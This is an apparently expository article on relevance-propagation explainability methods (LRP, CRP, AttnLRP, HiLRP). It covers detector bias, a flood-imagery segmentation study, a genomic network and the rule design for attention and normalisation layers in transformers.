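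Changing the picture or the network gives more direct evidence. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6 used dog channels when it detected frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one photograph, the network no longer found the frisbee. Zeroing the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% across photographs with both a dog and a frisbee, but made no significant difference in photographs without a dog. The bias is therefore real, but it is small on average unless other channels also carry information about the dog.

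Zeroing the channels for people hurt surfboard detections more than zeroing the surfboard channels hurt detections of people. In some photographs, zeroing just three background channels made the network miss the surfboard. In the training data, 97% of the surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of the people appear with a surfboard. A network can therefore gain much more by using people as a clue to surfboards than by doing the reverse.

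### Floods seen from a drone

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to drone photographs of floods in Germany's Ahr valley. It uses YOLOv6 to detect cars and PIDNet, a fast segmentation network, to outline the water.

PIDNet needed a new rule. It has three parallel branches, and where they meet, it multiplies the signal $x$ from one branch by a gate $\sigma(g)$, a number between 0 and 1 computed from another. LRP's proportional rule divides sums, and this is a product. Heydari and colleagues gave the whole relevance to the signal:

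$$R_x = R_y, \qquad R_g = 0$$

If the signal $x$ is 4 and the gate is 0.5, the output is 2, and the rule assigns all of the output's relevance to $x$. The rationale is that the gate only modulates the signal, so the output's relevance already includes the gate's effect. The rule conserves relevance, but a channel that influences the result only through gates will never appear in an explanation.

The branches also complicate the flipping test, because it is unclear how to rank the channels of parallel layers against each other. Heydari and colleagues therefore tested only PIDNet's last four convolutional layers, which come after the branches merge. On both networks, the epsilon rule, the gradient and Grad-CAM gave good rankings, while ranking by activation was only slightly better than a random order.

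They then used PCX, which groups predictions by how relevance is distributed over the channels, to find four typical ways of detecting a car. The prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and assorted blurry vehicles. The last group made up 11% of the training samples and differed greatly from the average car prediction, which suggests poor image quality. A system could warn its users when a new detection falls into this group.

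In one example, the network detected a roof window as a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a channel named "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype. The channel is in the network's stem, its first layers, where each channel covers only a few pixels. It can respond to a bright edge but hardly to a car window, so the name presumably describes how later layers use it. Heydari and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and one caught error doesn't show how many mistakes the method would miss or how many correct detections it would flag.

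### Bases in place of pixels

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, the October 2026 paper on the CUTTIE tests for groups of channels, applies CRP to a network that processes DNA sequences. The network takes 512 bases from the zebrafish genome and predicts how accessible that stretch of DNA is to proteins in each of 12 cell types of the embryo. The input is a grid with 512 columns, one per base, and four rows, one each for A, C, G and T. Each column has a 1 in the row of the base at that position. The filters slide along the sequence, so each channel has one value per position, and CRP can mask it as it would a channel in an image classifier.

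The researchers built the network to suit LRP. They left out max-pooling and the usual fully connected final layers, both of which interfere with conservation, and they dropped batch normalisation after finding that it distorted the relevances. The network's predictions still had an average correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.44 for a simple model that counts short DNA words.

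For a conditional map, the backward pass starts at the score for one cell type and continues through a single channel to the bases that feed it. The researchers used the flat rule in the first layer, where each filter covers 21 positions with four possible letters each. This rule gives all 84 inputs the same share of relevance, including letters that aren't in the sequence. The researchers kept only the share of the letter that is present, which is a quarter of the relevance. A single map can therefore show roughly where a channel responded, but not which of the 21 bases caused the response. The basic rule, which they used in all the other layers, would have shown this.

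The important letters emerge only when a program compares many sequences. The concepts the researchers expected are motifs, short patterns to which particular proteins bind, and nobody can recognise these reliably by looking at a map. They therefore gave names to the 112 channels that had passed their tests, out of 352, by searching a database:

1. For a channel and a cell type, take the 500 stretches of DNA in which the channel had the most relevance for that cell type.
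2. Compute the conditional map for each.
3. Use TF-MoDISco, an existing program, to find patterns that recur in the highlighted parts.
4. Compare each pattern with the 1,019 known vertebrate motifs in the JASPAR database and report the closest.

Among the first-layer channels, one relevant to endoderm matched the motif of the protein GATA2, and one relevant to the neural crest matched TFAP2E. Both proteins have known roles in those tissues. A single match means little, because the procedure always looks for the closest of more than a thousand motifs. Stronger evidence is that whole families of motifs appeared in the expected tissues, such as SOX motifs in neural cells and HOX motifs in the posterior mesoderm, although the network's training data contained no information about motifs. The results cover only the selected channels, so they don't show whether the other 240 would have matched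 less well.

The database is a better check on channel names than people's opinions of example images, because it was compiled independently of the network. But a correctly named channel can still be untrustworthy. In a simulation with known answers, some channels were shortcuts that affected the network's output but were unrelated to the true outcome. Their maps contained motifs as clean as those in the useful channels' maps, and only the statistical tests distinguished the two kinds of channel.

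The supplement to the original CRP paper includes a short time series example, in which a conditional map marks moments in a signal instead of places in an image.

### Why attention breaks the proportional rule

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information:

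$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token and collects them in $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, which gives one score per key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ only keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

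LRP's proportional rule was made for neurons that add up their inputs with fixed weights. In attention, the weights depend on the image or the text, so $AV$ is a product of two sets of activations, like the gates in PIDNet. Softmax doesn't add up contributions either. If two scores are both 0, softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, although neither score contributed anything.

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply repeatedly, causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. The numbers 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. If we double them to 6 and 2, the result is still 1 and −1. Because this scaling doesn't change the output, input times gradient adds up to almost exactly zero, as with CLIP's normalised vectors, and practically all the relevance disappears. *RelP* (2025),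 which uses relevance to find circuits in language models, calls this relevance collapse.

### AttnLRP

In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, several of whom had also developed CRP, derived a rule for each of these operations. For normalisation, they treat the standard deviation as a constant, as Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. This leaves a division by a fixed number, which relevance passes through unchanged.

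The method splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, each factor gets half of the relevance of the result, 2. Input times gradient would assign 2 to each factor, doubling the total.

For softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line at the current scores. With $x_i$ for the scores, $s_i$ for the weights and $R'_i$ for the relevance of the weights, the scores receive

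$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

If two scores are 1.1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight has a relevance of 4 and the second has none, the first score gets $1.1 \times (4 - 0.75 \times 4) = 1.1$ and the second gets 0. The remaining 2.9 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss of relevance by arguing that softmax gives non-zero weights even when all scores are zero, so part of its output is not due to any input.

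A problem with the rule, however, is that relevance can move from one token's score to another's even when the attention weights stay the same. Subtracting 1.1 from both scores doesn't change the weights, but the first score becomes 0 and gets no relevance, while the second becomes −1.1 and gets 1.1.

Ali and colleagues had avoided propagating relevance through softmax. Their method, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values, which is in effect the rule for PIDNet's gates. CP-LRP preserves more relevance but assigns none to the queries and keys, so it can't explain why a token attended to one place and not another.

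Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by removing tokens or image patches. The first three columns below give the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant parts first and the other for removing the most relevant first. The last two columns give the share of questions about a text for which the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. Higher values are better in all columns.

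| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weighted by gradient | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

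AttnLRP usually did clearly better than CP-LRP on language models. On the vision transformer (ViT), however, changing the rule for the ordinary linear layers from epsilon to gamma raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only another 0.13. Most of the improvement for photographs therefore came from suppressing noise in the linear layers. These results are from 2024, and newer systems have long since overtaken all of the language models in the table.

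### Neurons in place of channels

A feed-forward block follows each attention layer and passes every token separately through a layer of neurons. Achtibat and colleagues treat these neurons as the units that encode concepts. This resembles CRP's use of channels, because a feed-forward neuron applies the same weights to every token, just as a filter applies the same weights at every position. Masking a neuron for all tokens therefore corresponds to masking a channel. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early versions of LRP for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

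When a feed-forward neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the token's representation. In a language model, comparing this list with the vocabulary shows which next words the neuron makes more likely. This is a second way to find out what a neuron does, besides looking at the texts that activate it. Image classifiers have no direct equivalent.

Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant. The sentences that activate this neuron most are about cold temperatures, and the words it promotes include "freezing" and "Arctic". When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Amplifying a neuron for dryness gave "desert".

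These examples show that the neurons affect the output in the way their names suggest. They are weaker evidence of relevance, since strongly amplifying a neuron for sweets may well produce output about candy whether or not the neuron was relevant to the original prediction. The researchers also chose the example sentences by activation, which can mislead, as it did for channel 350 of VGG-16. They could have used RelMax with AttnLRP instead.

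The documentation of LXT, the accompanying software, also suggests using relevance to label sparse autoencoder features, which are another possible substitute for channels.

### Vision transformers since 2024

Work on vision transformers has moved back towards CP-LRP. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a newer method, DAVE, that, like CP-LRP, holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured the fraction of the class score that remained after the backward pass. It was 0.29 with AttnLRP's softmax rule and 0.82 with CP-LRP. AttnLRP located objects better on a standard vision transformer, but its maps were further from an exact breakdown of the score.

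Conserving relevance matters more for CRP than for a heatmap. A heatmap is still useful if it is correct only up to a constant factor, but CRP compares the total relevance of hidden units and reports each total as a share of the prediction. If an attention layer absorbs 70% of the relevance, a unit below it may rank low because little relevance reached its layer.

The problem is worse in newer vision transformers, many of which restrict attention to windows, progressively merge patches or replace softmax with an operation that needs less computation. When Nishankar and colleagues applied attention-aware LRP to five such networks without adding new rules, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The heatmaps still marked the right objects, because even a map that sums to zero has a highest point. Looking at the heatmaps would therefore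 not reveal that the relevance values had become meaningless.

To solve this, they sort every operation into one of four types (linear maps, products of activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement) and give each type one rule. If each rule conserves relevance, so does any network built from these operations, apart from the effect of biases and stabilisers. They tested this on ten architectures against 14 other methods. On EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that takes less compute but on which Grad-CAM fails, the highest point of the HiLRP map fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. They warn that this test is easy to pass when objects are large and central, because a method that always points near the middle of the picture would also score well. One of the ten architectures, MobileViT, contains normalisation and gating that their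 rules don't yet cover.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a more general method, DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients. It needs rules for those operations but not for each new kind of layer, so it could save CRP users much of the work of adapting LRP to each architecture.

All of this improves the calculations CRP would rely on in a transformer, but there is little evidence about concepts. Achtibat and colleagues evaluated heatmaps on vision transformers and manipulated neurons only in a language model. Nishankar and colleagues evaluated maps over pixels, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score whole tokens. In their main experiments, none of these researchers switched off a vision transformer's hidden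 units in order of relevance, as channel flipping does, or asked people what they learned from unit-by-unit explanations. The deletion tests on CLIP come closest, but they used sparse-autoencoder features ranked by activation times gradient, without LRP.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies LRP with the CP-LRP setting to DINOv3, a large vision transformer, to see where it finds biological concepts in photographs of animals. The concept heatmaps were often nearly the same except for their sign, which depended on the concept label. This happened because each backward pass started from the network's representation of a training example, and these representations were so closely aligned that the passes gave almost the same result.
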